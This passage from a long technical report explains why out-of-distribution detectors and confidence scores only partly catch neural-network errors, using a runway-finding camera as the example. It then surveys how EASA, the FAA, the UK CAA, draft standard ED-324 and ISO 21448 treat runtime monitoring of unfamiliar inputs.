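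Real checks do worse than this limit because their developers don't know which internal values matter. A common check uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the centre of a class, relative to how widely the training features spread in each direction. When Li and colleagues used the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions, the score rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer who selects features that reveal fog might make the check worse at finding solar farms.

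Confidence scores have a different weakness, because they can also be low for familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and a network may split its confidence between two correct labels. In the study, confidence scored only about 0.6 at separating such photographs from images of unfamiliar objects, where 0.5 is guessing. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

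They found a similar result with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It gave confident answers to more than 90% of the sentence pairs from two other collections. But one of those collections sets the same task, so the model may have answered many of its pairs correctly. Accepting those correctly answered pairs is a failure if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs, but not if it is meant to detect errors.

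Training a network on examples of unfamiliar images helps only to a degree. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network to be unsure about a set of these images. It became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but its accuracy on familiar objects with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. In another, they added an "anything else" class to a network that recognised keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as training examples for that class. The network then put bottles and cans in the new class, but couldn't reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

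Li and colleagues conclude that developers have to choose between handling a change in the input and detecting it. Developers try to make a network's internal values insensitive to snow or noise so that its answers stay correct. If they succeed, they can't also use those values to detect the snow or noise. Comparing whole images or using a separate weather sensor avoids this conflict.

### Why a likelihood can favour the wrong images

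A generative model learns the distribution of the images themselves, so it seems better suited to measuring familiarity. A monitor could use it for the density test described earlier, rejecting images with a low likelihood. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) tried this with several kinds of model, measuring likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a more likely image.

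| Images used for training | Images tested | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | New CIFAR-10 images | 3.46 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | House numbers | 2.39 |
| Clothing | New images of clothing | 2.96 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 |

The models rated the unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones, and averaging five models didn't help. The effect depended on which dataset the model was trained on, though, because a model trained on house numbers didn't rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely.

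The researchers' explanation is that the house numbers "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. A simple model shows why this matters. If each of d pixel values follows a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1, then

log-likelihood = constant − (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²)/2

The sum of squares is about d for a typical training image and about 0.8d for an image with a variance of 0.8, so the second image's log-likelihood is 0.1d higher. A uniformly grey image has a sum of 0 and the highest likelihood, although hardly any training image looks like it. In one colour channel, the variance of the house numbers was about 80% of the variance of CIFAR-10. Nalisnick and colleagues also found that making an image greyer could raise its likelihood.

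This weakness would be dangerous for the runway camera. Fog makes an image greyer, so a model trained on clear days might rate a foggy image as more familiar than a clear approach. Engineers could also reject images whose likelihood is unusually high, but Li and colleagues warn that "typical" can be defined in several ways, and the choice between them can be arbitrary.

A more accurate generative model doesn't necessarily help either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs are numbers centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones are numbers centred on 2. A correct model of the familiar inputs rates 2 and −2 as equally likely. A wrong model, centred far to the left, gives lower likelihoods to larger numbers, so it separates the two groups better. Li and colleagues also found that making a model of image features fit the familiar data less well improved detection. These results count against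 using likelihood alone as a similarity check. They don't rule out generative models, since Nalisnick and colleagues cite other measures and training methods that do detect unfamiliar images.

### Confidence scores compared with dedicated detectors

If the aim is to catch errors, the most direct test is to compare all kinds of score on how well they catch them. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) makes this comparison for methods that researchers had previously tested in separate fields, using familiar images, damaged images, new varieties of familiar classes and entirely new classes.

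Their measure is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. If a network gives four answers and one is wrong, a good score ranks the wrong answer last, so the error rates after accepting one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 25%, which average about 6%. If the score ranks the wrong answer first, the average is 52%. The table gives some results for a vision transformer.

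| Test images | Network's confidence | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs, familiar conditions | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| New varieties of familiar classes (BREEDS) | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| Damaged CIFAR-100 images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10 mixed with very different new classes | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| House numbers mixed with CIFAR-10 images | 5.3% | 4.9% |

No method consistently did better than plain confidence. The dedicated OOD detectors did best mainly when the new classes looked very different from the familiar ones. This is strong evidence against assuming that a similarity check predicts errors best, but weaker evidence about the runway finder, which reports positions and may have no confidence score.

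The comparison also showed that some confidence scores are so close to 100% that a computer rounds them to exactly 1 and can no longer rank them. With the usual 32-bit numbers, this rounding lowered one transformer's ability to separate right from wrong answers on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 86%.

Later results are largely similar. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares, 2025) again found that simple confidence scores were best at detecting misclassified images. On convolutional networks, scores based on feature geometry did better compared with confidence scores as the inputs grew less familiar. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), confidence matched or beat feature distance on every ranking measure, though only on familiar images. Results also vary with the task. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax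 Confidence?* (2026) cites a comparison on medical images in which no single score was best throughout.

One recent method does improve on confidence. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that confidence barely responds to changes in a network's internal values that leave the gap between its answers the same. Most feature-based detectors don't make up for this, because they measure how clearly an input belongs to one class, which the confidence score already reflects. Shin and Kim instead measure whether the rest of the internal values are typical of the class the network chose. Adding this measure to confidence matched or improved the ranking of errors in 382 of 385 comparisons across five networks. The largest gains came on naturally changed images, and the method used only familiar data to choose its settings. A measure of likeness can therefore help predict errors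 if it adds information the confidence score lacks.

Good results on photographs may not carry over to other data. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on networks that predict the properties of materials. Over 264 settings, every detector that had no labelled unfamiliar examples had a median score within 0.01 of guessing. Detection tended to be better where the network's error differed more between familiar and unfamiliar materials. This suggests that the network could handle some of the undetected materials, but the detectors would still be of little use for identifying inputs that the test evidence doesn't cover.

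### When a monitor can learn to recognise the unfamiliar

These experiments leave open whether a better method could succeed everywhere. Fang, Li and colleagues proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022) that none can. They call detection learnable if some method, given only familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the best achievable performance as the number of examples grows. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Whether such a method exists depends on which combinations are considered.

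- If the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can be anything at all, detection isn't learnable. The main obstacle is overlap, where the same image could come from either distribution.
- If the two never overlap, detection still isn't learnable with ordinary fully connected networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite.
- If a minimum distance separates all familiar inputs from all unfamiliar ones, detection is learnable under some further conditions, such as a bounded range of inputs.

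Snowfall in May shows why overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs causes trouble. Suppose that snow appears in 1% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones. Accepting snow images lets through half of the unfamiliar images, while rejecting them loses 1% of the familiar ones. If both mistakes count equally, rejection is better only when more than about 2% of all inputs are unfamiliar. Engineers can't estimate that share or the 50% figure from the training data, however many images they collect, because the data contain no unfamiliar images.

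The exception for a finite number of inputs technically includes digital images, but there are too many possible images for it to be of much practical help. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions. Without some assumption about which images belong together, a monitor's output could be guaranteed correct only for images it had already been given.

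In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), Fang and colleagues extended the work by proving similar limits for methods that only have to rank familiar images above unfamiliar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more optimistic results by allowing the number of examples needed to differ from one distribution to another, instead of requiring one number that suffices for all. Detection then becomes learnable in more cases, including some where unfamiliar inputs can be close to familiar ones but the probabilities change smoothly, though ruling out overlap between the two is still not enough on its own.

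One method assumes that every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every possible familiar one. The monitor accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. Under this assumption, it never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill the familiar region. But engineers must know τ in advance, and they can't determine from the training images how different an unforeseen object will be.

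The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee that a monitor trained on familiar data will recognise every unfamiliar input. A monitor may still work well on fog, snow or a cracked lens, and a developer can test for those. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may succeed in practice because real data are easier to handle than the worst case. A claim about a particular monitor must rest on tests with specific kinds of unfamiliar input, and extending that claim to other kinds is an assumption.

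### Marking where the test evidence ends

Supporters of similarity checks can reply to Guérin and colleagues that the checks were never meant to predict errors. A perfect check lets through only errors on familiar inputs, and the test set already measures how often those errors occur. In the runway illustration, removing every unfamiliar image leaves an error rate of 0.1%, the same rate as in testing. If that rate is too high, the developer needs a better network or another sensor.

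This reply also applies to the rejected snow image, because on the weaker reading a warning means only that no test evidence supports the answer. Hodge and colleagues point out that engineers can also respond to detections by retraining the network and revising the safety case. After a snow image is rejected, they could collect labelled snow images and eventually gain approval for winter use. Until then, the rejection still prevents the aircraft from using a correct answer.

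However, the reply fails if the check can't recognise unfamiliar inputs, so it doesn't answer Li or Nalisnick and their colleagues. Suppose a real check accepts 95% of familiar images and 60% of unfamiliar ones, and that within each group the network's error rate is the same on accepted images as on rejected ones. The error rate among accepted runway images is then about 0.29%, which is better than the 0.4% without a check but almost three times the rate that the tests support. To keep unfamiliar images from adding more than about 0.01 percentage points to the error rate, the check would have to reject roughly 97% of them.

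### Errors for which there are no examples

Guérin and colleagues argue that engineers should measure error detection directly because this is easy with labelled data. That is true for conditions where someone has collected and labelled images. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026), for instance, describes a monitor that learns from labelled cases in which an object detector missed a person. Developers could treat the taxiway error the same way, since they would have plenty of examples from familiar airports.

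Engineers can't train an error predictor on a danger that nobody has foreseen. A monitor trained on errors at summer airports has no examples of errors caused by solar farms, and its success at the airports is weak evidence that it would catch them. This is a good reason not to replace similarity checks entirely with trained error predictors. It doesn't justify rejecting confidence scores, which need no examples of errors and did well in the comparison by Jaeger and colleagues. Similarity checks share part of the problem, because engineers can build one from familiar images alone but need unfamiliar images to find out how often it works.

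### Using both kinds of check

Detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors can work together because they address different gaps. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) treats them as complementary and proposes measures that score a classifier on both at once. But combining them doesn't always improve results. When Li and colleagues added a confidence score to a feature distance, the sum helped some networks on one collection of unfamiliar images but gave no clear advantage on others. In *ShiftGuard*, a combination of three signals couldn't guarantee a 5% error target with 250 labelled images for calibration, and with 500 it accepted substantially fewer answers than confidence alone.

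A simpler design rejects an answer if either check warns. It catches at least as many errors as the better check alone, but it can also reject more correct answers. If each check rejects 1% of correct answers, the pair rejects between 1% and 2%. For the runway finder, engineers would first have to add an estimate of uncertainty, which might catch the taxiway error. The similarity check might catch the solar farm. If the network is confident that a familiar taxiway is the runway, neither check will warn, and only an independent source such as radio guidance can reveal the error.

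## What aviation regulators and standards ask for

EASA, the European regulator, has come closer than any other aviation authority to making a similarity check a condition of approval. In March 2024 it published Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning, a guide to the evidence it expects from applicants, the companies seeking approval for a system that contains a network. EASA lists "detection of OoD input data" among the minimum requirements that applicants should write for the learned component, using OoD for out-of-distribution (OOD). Its objectives don't specify how to measure whether an image is OOD, how unusual an image must be before the component rejects it, or how many unusual images the component may miss.

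### A requirement to detect unfamiliar inputs

EASA organises the Concept Paper around numbered objectives that typically begin "The applicant should". For some objectives, it adds "anticipated means of compliance", which are methods it expects to accept as evidence that the objective is met.

EASA asks for OOD detection in an objective called DA-02. For the component's operation, DA-02 lists monitoring the operational design domain (ODD), monitoring performance, detecting OOD inputs and recording data. Because EASA lists OOD detection separately from ODD monitoring, a developer can't meet the objective just by checking the ODD's stated conditions. For example, the solar image meets every condition in the runway finder's ODD, but no training image contains a solar farm.

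Two related objectives ask applicants to validate each requirement, by confirming that it is the right one, and to verify that the component meets it. A developer who writes "the component shall reject unfamiliar images" therefore has to define "unfamiliar" precisely enough to test. EASA leaves that definition to the developer. The developer could decide that out-of-distribution (OOD) means fog, blur and camera faults, test the component on those, and satisfy the wording of DA-02 without any evidence of how it handles new objects beside the runway.

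### Monitoring inputs, outputs and confidence

Five more objectives cover what the system should be able to monitor while it runs. The last column of the table gives invented examples for the runway finder.

| Objective | Ability the system should have | Possible form in the runway finder |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-04 | Indicate the level of confidence in the output, based on measurements or on estimated uncertainty | An expected error, in pixels, for each corner |
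| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs are within the ODD, in both range and distribution | A check on distance, angle and brightness, and on how usual their values are |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs are within the specified performance limits | A check that the four corners could belong to a real runway |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence is within the specified level | Rejection of any answer with an expected error above two pixels |
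| EXP-08 | Record the results of monitoring under EXP-05, EXP-06 and EXP-07 | A log of every rejection |

EXP-05 appears to call for a similarity check because it uses the word "distribution", and it does call for more than a range check. Suppose the ODD allows distances from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and any sun height above 10 degrees, but every training image taken close to the runway shows a high sun. A close approach with a low sun is within both ranges, even though that combination never occurred in training. A monitor that compared combinations of values with the training data could detect it.

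However, EXP-05 refers to the range and distribution of input parameters, and under another objective, applicants define the ODD as a set of parameters. If those parameters are distance, angle and brightness, the solar farm may not change any of them. A developer could also interpret EXP-05 as calling for a comparison between a month of flights and the training data, because a distribution describes many images. EASA gives the example of using recorded data to look for drift from the original ODD assumptions. DA-02 therefore supports a check on single images more clearly than EXP-05 does.

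EXP-05 doesn't clearly call for a warning in flight either. EASA places all five objectives in the part of the Concept Paper about information for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators. It asks applicants to record the monitoring results, but describes them only as a "possible contributor" to the explanations that pilots receive. A monitor that wrote its results to a file for engineers to read after landing might satisfy EXP-05 and EXP-08. The file would help them improve the network, but wouldn't stop the autopilot from following a wrong answer.

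EASA asks for confidence estimates as well as input monitoring because it assumes the system's outputs may not always be fully reliable. The four invented images show why a developer might want both, along with the output check in EXP-06. A visibility sensor could show that the fog image is outside the ODD. The taxiway image would pass an input check, but the output check might catch the error if the taxiway is much narrower than any runway. The same check might reject the solar farm because of its shape, without comparing it with the training data. The snow image could pass all of these checks, as it should, but a strict OOD detector written to meet DA-02 might reject it.

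The recordings serve a separate purpose, which is to check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. EASA wants them to contain enough information to determine the nature, time and severity of each departure from expected behaviour, reconstruct the surrounding inputs and outputs, and follow long-term trends. Applicants should also set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for this continuing assessment before the system enters service. If the log showed that rejections at one airport had risen from one image in a thousand to one in fifty, the developer could look at the rejected images and find the new solar farm. If the monitor had accepted those images, the developer could not detect the problem from the log unless pilots or another system reported the wrong positions.

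### What should happen outside the permitted conditions

EASA distinguishes between the ODD of the learned component and the operational domain (OD) of the whole system. An input such as the fog image can be outside the ODD but inside the OD, and the system then has to perform its function by other means. If the input is also outside the OD, EASA accepts that the system can't perform its function and expects alerts and procedures to keep the flight safe.

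To deal with such inputs, EASA expects developers to need one or more of the following:

- monitoring that detects when an input is outside the ODD or the OD
- functions that allow the learned component to keep delivering the intended behaviour outside its ODD
- functions that keep the whole system safe outside its OD

For images, the agency says developers could consider an OOD discriminator, which classes each input as in-distribution or OOD. A similarity check is therefore one option among several, a weaker position than in DA-02. The other options will often depend on detection too, because a backup that takes over outside the ODD needs a signal to trigger it. A source that runs all the time, such as radio guidance, does not need this trigger.

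### What the objectives leave to the developer

Two quite different monitors could satisfy the wording of DA-02 and EXP-05. For example, monitor A might reject 0.1% of familiar images and miss 60% of unfamiliar ones, while monitor B rejects 1% and misses 20%. In the earlier runway illustration, 1% of images are unfamiliar, and the network errs on 30% of those and on 0.1% of the rest. If the error rate within each group is the same for accepted and rejected images, the results are as follows.

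| | No monitor | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images rejected | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar images missed | 100% | 60% | 20% |
| Error rate among accepted images | 0.40% | 0.28% | 0.16% |

One figure may not suit every system, because a miss rate that is tolerable in a tool that suggests cruising altitudes might be unacceptable in one that guides a landing. The right balance also depends on what happens after a rejection. EASA uses the safety assessment to connect such figures to the consequences of failure. Where that assessment has to be quantitative, EASA expects the developer's performance measures to give a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure will occur. It also asks developers to evaluate possible failures together with the means of detecting them. A developer who relies on a monitor to meet a safety target therefore has to estimate how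 often the monitor misses. There is no agreed way to estimate this for unforeseen objects, and EASA's objectives don't provide one.

The Concept Paper's failure-rate calculation assumes that the data in operation resemble the development data. The developer takes the error measured on the development data, adds a margin for the generalisation gap, and converts the total into a probability of failure. If the measured error is 0.10% and a mathematical bound limits the gap to 0.05 percentage points, the developer plans for an error of 0.15%. EASA points out that such errors are averages and asks developers to look for parts of the ODD where the network does much worse. The bound still does not cover images from a different distribution.

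EASA mainly tries to prevent unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD through better preparation. It associates epistemic uncertainty with training data that don't adequately cover the ODD, or with an ODD that needs refining. It addresses this uncertainty through learning assurance, its term for the planned work that shows errors in training have been found and corrected and that the network generalises well enough. EASA expects the network to perform as specified on inputs within the ODD. The solar image is a counterexample, and OOD detection is the remaining safeguard if the preparation missed something.

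*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system's operation into requirements for the learned component. It identifies defining the operational domain (OD), the operational design domain (ODD) and the networks, and the links between them, as a key remaining challenge. Two developers who define different ODDs for the same landing task may disagree about which images their monitors should reject.

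### The reports behind the guidance

EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds autonomous flight control software. Their first joint project ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used a visual landing guidance system as its example, which has much the same task as the invented runway finder. The Concept Paper cites the project's report as its source for the OOD discriminator. When the report came out, EASA called it a first major step in defining learning assurance, although the work relied on certain assumptions and covered one specific use.

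The report is best known for its W-shaped development process. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing going up the other. The W adds a second V for data and training. This second V starts with collecting data that match the requirements, continues through training and testing, and ends with a check that developers used the right data throughout.

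All of these steps take place before the network enters service. They can support a guarantee about its average performance, but they can't ensure that the guarantee applies to the images it will receive once in use. To address this, the project combined the guarantee with runtime monitoring and with filtering, which compares successive outputs.

The second project, from July 2020 to May 2021, returned to monitoring because the partners considered it important enough to need more work. In the resulting report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) call a check that inputs fit the distribution identified during development "an essential prerequisite to guarantee performance on unseen data". They illustrate the analysis with a system that detects other aircraft. The 2024 version is a reissue with an added appendix on graphics processors.

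Their claim is stronger than EASA's later suggestion that developers could consider a discriminator. It is correct about the guarantee, but it doesn't show that every safe system needs such a check, since an independent source may reveal the errors instead. It also leaves open whether to check images one at a time or in groups, and how closely they have to fit.

The report's authority is also limited, since its disclaimer rules out any binding advice or expectation about future approvals. A regulator wrote it jointly with Daedalean, a company that wanted to sell such systems. Daedalean had an interest in showing that networks could gain approval, though a demand for OOD detection would have added to its work. The recommendation did influence later guidance. On its web page about the second project, EASA reports that it used some findings from both projects to draft its first guidance on machine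 learning, which it opened for consultation in April 2021.

### Guidance with a ceiling

EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of usable objectives, not yet as definitive or detailed guidance. It is not law, but applicants can use it to prepare for approval until formal rules exist. EASA can also refer to it in the conditions for a particular project, for example through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and an applicant will deal with an unusual issue. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA has already used the objectives this way with several manufacturers.

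For now, EASA also will not accept a learned component that contains software or hardware at assurance levels A or B, the levels for failures with catastrophic or hazardous effects. It says that operational experience is limited and that some of the more difficult objectives still lack a means of compliance at the highest levels. Developers can't lower the assurance level of an item inside the learned component by pointing to protection elsewhere in that component. The agency intends to revisit the restriction as it gains experience.

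The runway finder that an autopilot follows in fog would therefore be ineligible, however good its similarity check was. EASA could consider it in a less critical role, such as an aid that pilots check against a clear view of the runway. The argument for a similarity check is strongest for systems whose failure could kill many people, but EASA's request currently covers only less critical systems. The agency has not said that a check would be enough to lift the restriction.

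### The move from guidance to European rules

EASA is now turning this guidance into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA names Issue 02 as the basis for this work in its terms of reference, so the monitoring objectives are a likely starting point for the rules.

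A developer can't assume that the wording of the Concept Paper's objectives will survive. Slides on EASA's proposal show that the agency kept some of the ethics objectives as they were and moved parts of others under human factors. It could likewise merge or reword the objectives on monitoring. The terms of reference also provide for acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. If EASA specifies a measure of similarity or a method for testing a monitor, those documents would be the natural place to do it, because it could revise them without changing the underlying rule.

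In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, lists the operational domain and risk assessment among the main subjects of the consultation proposal. The same article reports that the pilots' association ECA wants the way AI systems work to be transparent and open to scrutiny, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable. A similarity check wouldn't meet this objection, because it can show that an image is unusual but doesn't explain how the network found the corners in an ordinary one.

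Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. The second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal. The proposed rules on AI were not binding at that point.

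On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper and invited comments until 12 August. This version (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. It also adds "advanced automation", where the human user may be at a remote location or absent. Issue 02 covers only systems that assist people or work in a team with them.

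The extension makes the response to a rejected image more important, because on an aircraft with nobody aboard or in control, a warning helps only if another part of the system can safely complete or abandon the landing.

In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions regulators could ask applicants. They include where the boundaries of the intended operational domain lie, whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, and how the applicant will detect data drift and unexpected behaviour after deployment. A regulator therefore has reason to ask about a similarity check, but the questions don't require the applicant to have one. EASA also says other countries need not copy its regulatory model unchanged.

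### The special condition in Europe and Britain

EASA used a special condition to make its guidance binding on individual designs before the new rules were ready. A special condition is a technical specification that a regulator prescribes when its ordinary standards don't adequately cover a new design feature. EASA wrote the three-page special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) after applicants proposed to include neural networks in their designs. It refers to the certification specifications for smaller aeroplanes, which EASA judged inadequate on explainability and ethics.

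The special condition requires the applicant to demonstrate compliance with every applicable objective in the Concept Paper's main chapter. This makes those objectives mandatory where the special condition applies, although their number and strictness depend on the type of system and its criticality. Any duty to detect OOD inputs comes from those objectives, because the special condition doesn't mention such inputs itself. It cites Issue 01 of the Concept Paper, from December 2021, rather than Issue 02, and adds no measure, threshold or permitted miss rate.

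Britain has followed EASA's approach. After the United Kingdom left the European aviation system, its Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) had to decide whether to adopt special conditions that EASA published later. CAA's *Adoption of new Special Conditions in relation to Airworthiness* covers 21 of them, including the one on machine learning, along with two means of compliance. All five responses to the consultation supported adoption, and none commented on the technical content. In April 2024 the CAA announced that it would adopt and publish the special conditions. The British position on similarity checks therefore comes from an earlier version of EASA's guidance, and nothing in the consultation suggests that anyone re-examined the technical question.

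Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2025) recommends that early uses of machine learning on military aircraft rely on models that stay fixed after training and operate within a defined ODD. It notes that designers can also make safety depend less on the learned component. A defined ODD protects the aircraft only if the crew or the system can recognise when conditions fall outside it.

### The industry standard that has yet to appear

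Regulators often leave technical detail to standards that industry and authorities write together, as they did with DO-178C for conventional software. The equivalent for machine learning will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE was aiming to publish it in June 2026. At that time, the first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, a European consultation was under way, and a second SAE ballot was due in March 2026. The target has since moved to the end of 2026, and EUROCAE doesn't expect supporting information and worked examples until June 2027.

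The draft standard concentrates on how developers build and verify the learned component. SAE International and EUROCAE say the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before entering service and stay fixed afterwards. Developers must first assess the hazards to find out whether they can use the standard. If they can, the number of objectives and the evidence required depend on the effect of a failure. The committee also sets system-level requirements for performance and data quality.

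The safeguards listed in the committee's 2025 presentation don't include a similarity check. This is weak evidence about the standard itself, since slides leave out most of the detail and the committee was still revising the draft. The committee describes a deployed network as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. That description is useful for deciding whether to install a network, but not for designing a runtime monitor, which has to handle a network that performs as specified on ordinary approaches and fails beside a solar farm.

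The draft also differs from EASA's guidance in scope. Both stop at level C for equipment on aircraft, but for ground systems used in air traffic management, which have their own assurance scales, the draft goes one level higher than EASA will initially accept. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA would want the standard to keep covering both aircraft and ground systems, and to reflect practices from a wide range of uses. The agency's main concern was that the standard might arrive too late to support EASA's rules. The comment period on the first proposal has since closed, before the standard was available.

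### The American approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe principles from its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, such as working within the existing approval system, beginning with less critical functions and relying on standards agreed with industry. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which is fixed before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and will start with learned AI. The roadmap doesn't prescribe detailed certification rules, so it contains no general requirement for a similarity check.

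The FAA settles new questions in an issue paper, which records the agreed way for one applicant to show that its design complies. For a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes, Collins Aerospace supplied a description of the network and its operational design domain (ODD), an account of the training data and process, and test results. The FAA has also told industry which characteristics of a trained network it expects applicants to address. Developers should write requirements for each characteristic and show that the deployed system meets them.

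| Characteristic | What the developer has to address |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs match the expected ones in the data |
| Behaviour | Outputs inside the ODD (intended) and outside it (unintended) |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | A quantitative assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
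| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values |

A similarity check could be one way to deal with unintended behaviour, by rejecting outputs for images outside the ODD. Under the definitions, however, the network's wrong answer to the solar image counts as intended behaviour, because the image is unfamiliar but meets all the ODD's stated conditions. The FAA would expect the developer to prevent that error through data completeness, by covering the valid inputs so well that none is unfamiliar.

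This expectation is reasonable for the cruising-altitude network because it replaces a slower conventional algorithm, which the developer could presumably run to get correct answers wherever the training data had gaps. A runway finder has no such algorithm to fall back on, so its developer would have to explain to the FAA what happens when an image falls into a gap in the data. The FAA's list doesn't specify a similarity check as the answer, and it gives no similarity measure or miss rate for developers who choose one.

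The FAA's reservations about the draft standard could make evidence about runtime monitors more important. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA considers the draft too focused on the development process and would prefer more evaluation of the finished product. A monitor is part of that product, and a developer can test how many wrong answers it lets through. The FAA and EASA could still reach different conclusions about the same system, so Bezzecchi and colleagues advise manufacturers to build learned components modularly so that they can satisfy the stricter regulator on each point. EASA is currently stricter about unfamiliar inputs, and a manufacturer that wants to sell one camera system in both the US and Europe would have to plan for OOD detection.

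## What road, medical and cross-industry rules ask for

The main rules for cars, industrial machinery and medical devices address unfamiliar inputs less directly than EASA does. They rely more on restricting where a system operates, telling users about its limits and monitoring how it performs after release. They also differ in legal force. A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory, guidance states what a regulator recommends, and a law binds everyone it covers.

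### Hazards without a fault

Carmakers have a standard for faults, ISO 26262, which covers causes such as a broken component or a programming error. A neural network can cause an accident without either. Suppose a car brakes when its network detects a pedestrian ahead in camera images. The network could miss a person carrying a large mirror even when every part of the car is working as its engineers built it.

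ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, deals with hazards of this kind, which come from "functional insufficiencies", meaning an incomplete specification or a limit on what the system can do. The standard applies to vehicles whose safety depends on complex sensors and algorithms, from driver assistance to full automation. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, sells the full text but makes the introduction, scope, list of contents and some definitions public. The introduction describes such hazards as particularly relevant to systems that use machine learning.

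In ISO's model, an insufficiency can lead to harm only when a triggering condition, such as the mirror, activates it and makes the car behave hazardously. Even then, somebody is hurt only if a person is in the way and nobody regains control in time. Engineers therefore look for triggering conditions as well as weaknesses in the network.

The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples here are invented.

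| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian crosses in daylight, and tests show that the car brakes | A pedestrian crosses in front of a low sun, which engineers know can dazzle the camera |
| Unknown | A person on stilts crosses, which nobody considered, and the car brakes | A person crosses carrying a mirror, which nobody considered, and the car doesn't brake |

The software company itemis explains that the goal is to shrink both hazardous areas. Engineers improve the system to handle known hazards and search for unknown ones. *What is SOTIF*, from the simulation software vendor Ansys, prioritizes converting unknown hazards into known ones.

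In this scheme, a scenario is "unknown" if the engineers haven't thought of it, which is different from being out-of-distribution (OOD), or unlike the training data. Engineers may know that snow occurs and still have no training images of it. Conversely, the training data may contain hundreds of pedestrians partly hidden by parked vans, and nobody may have noticed that the network handles them badly. A similarity check might flag the snow, but it would probably accept the pedestrian behind the van. Engineers can find the problem with hidden pedestrians by examining errors on data they already have.

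For known hazards, the contents list includes modifying the system, restricting its function and handing over authority, for instance to the driver. A runtime check could support the last two. ISO's definition of a fallback includes the response of the driver or the automation after "detection of a functional insufficiency", and its examples are a car leaving its operational design domain (ODD) and ice blocking a sensor. A similarity check could trigger the same response, although the public text doesn't mention one. Ice on a sensor is also much easier to detect than an object unlike anything in the network's training data.

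The standard has a separate clause on estimating the remaining risk from unknown hazards. Developers set an acceptance criterion, which may be a number, such as one accident in a given distance. If the criterion were one hazardous event in 10 million kilometres, developers would need about 30 million kilometres of driving without such an event, based on the statistics described earlier. As with a network's test set, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the test. ISO also expects manufacturers to keep watching for problems once the cars are on sale, and added a clause on this to the 2022 edition.

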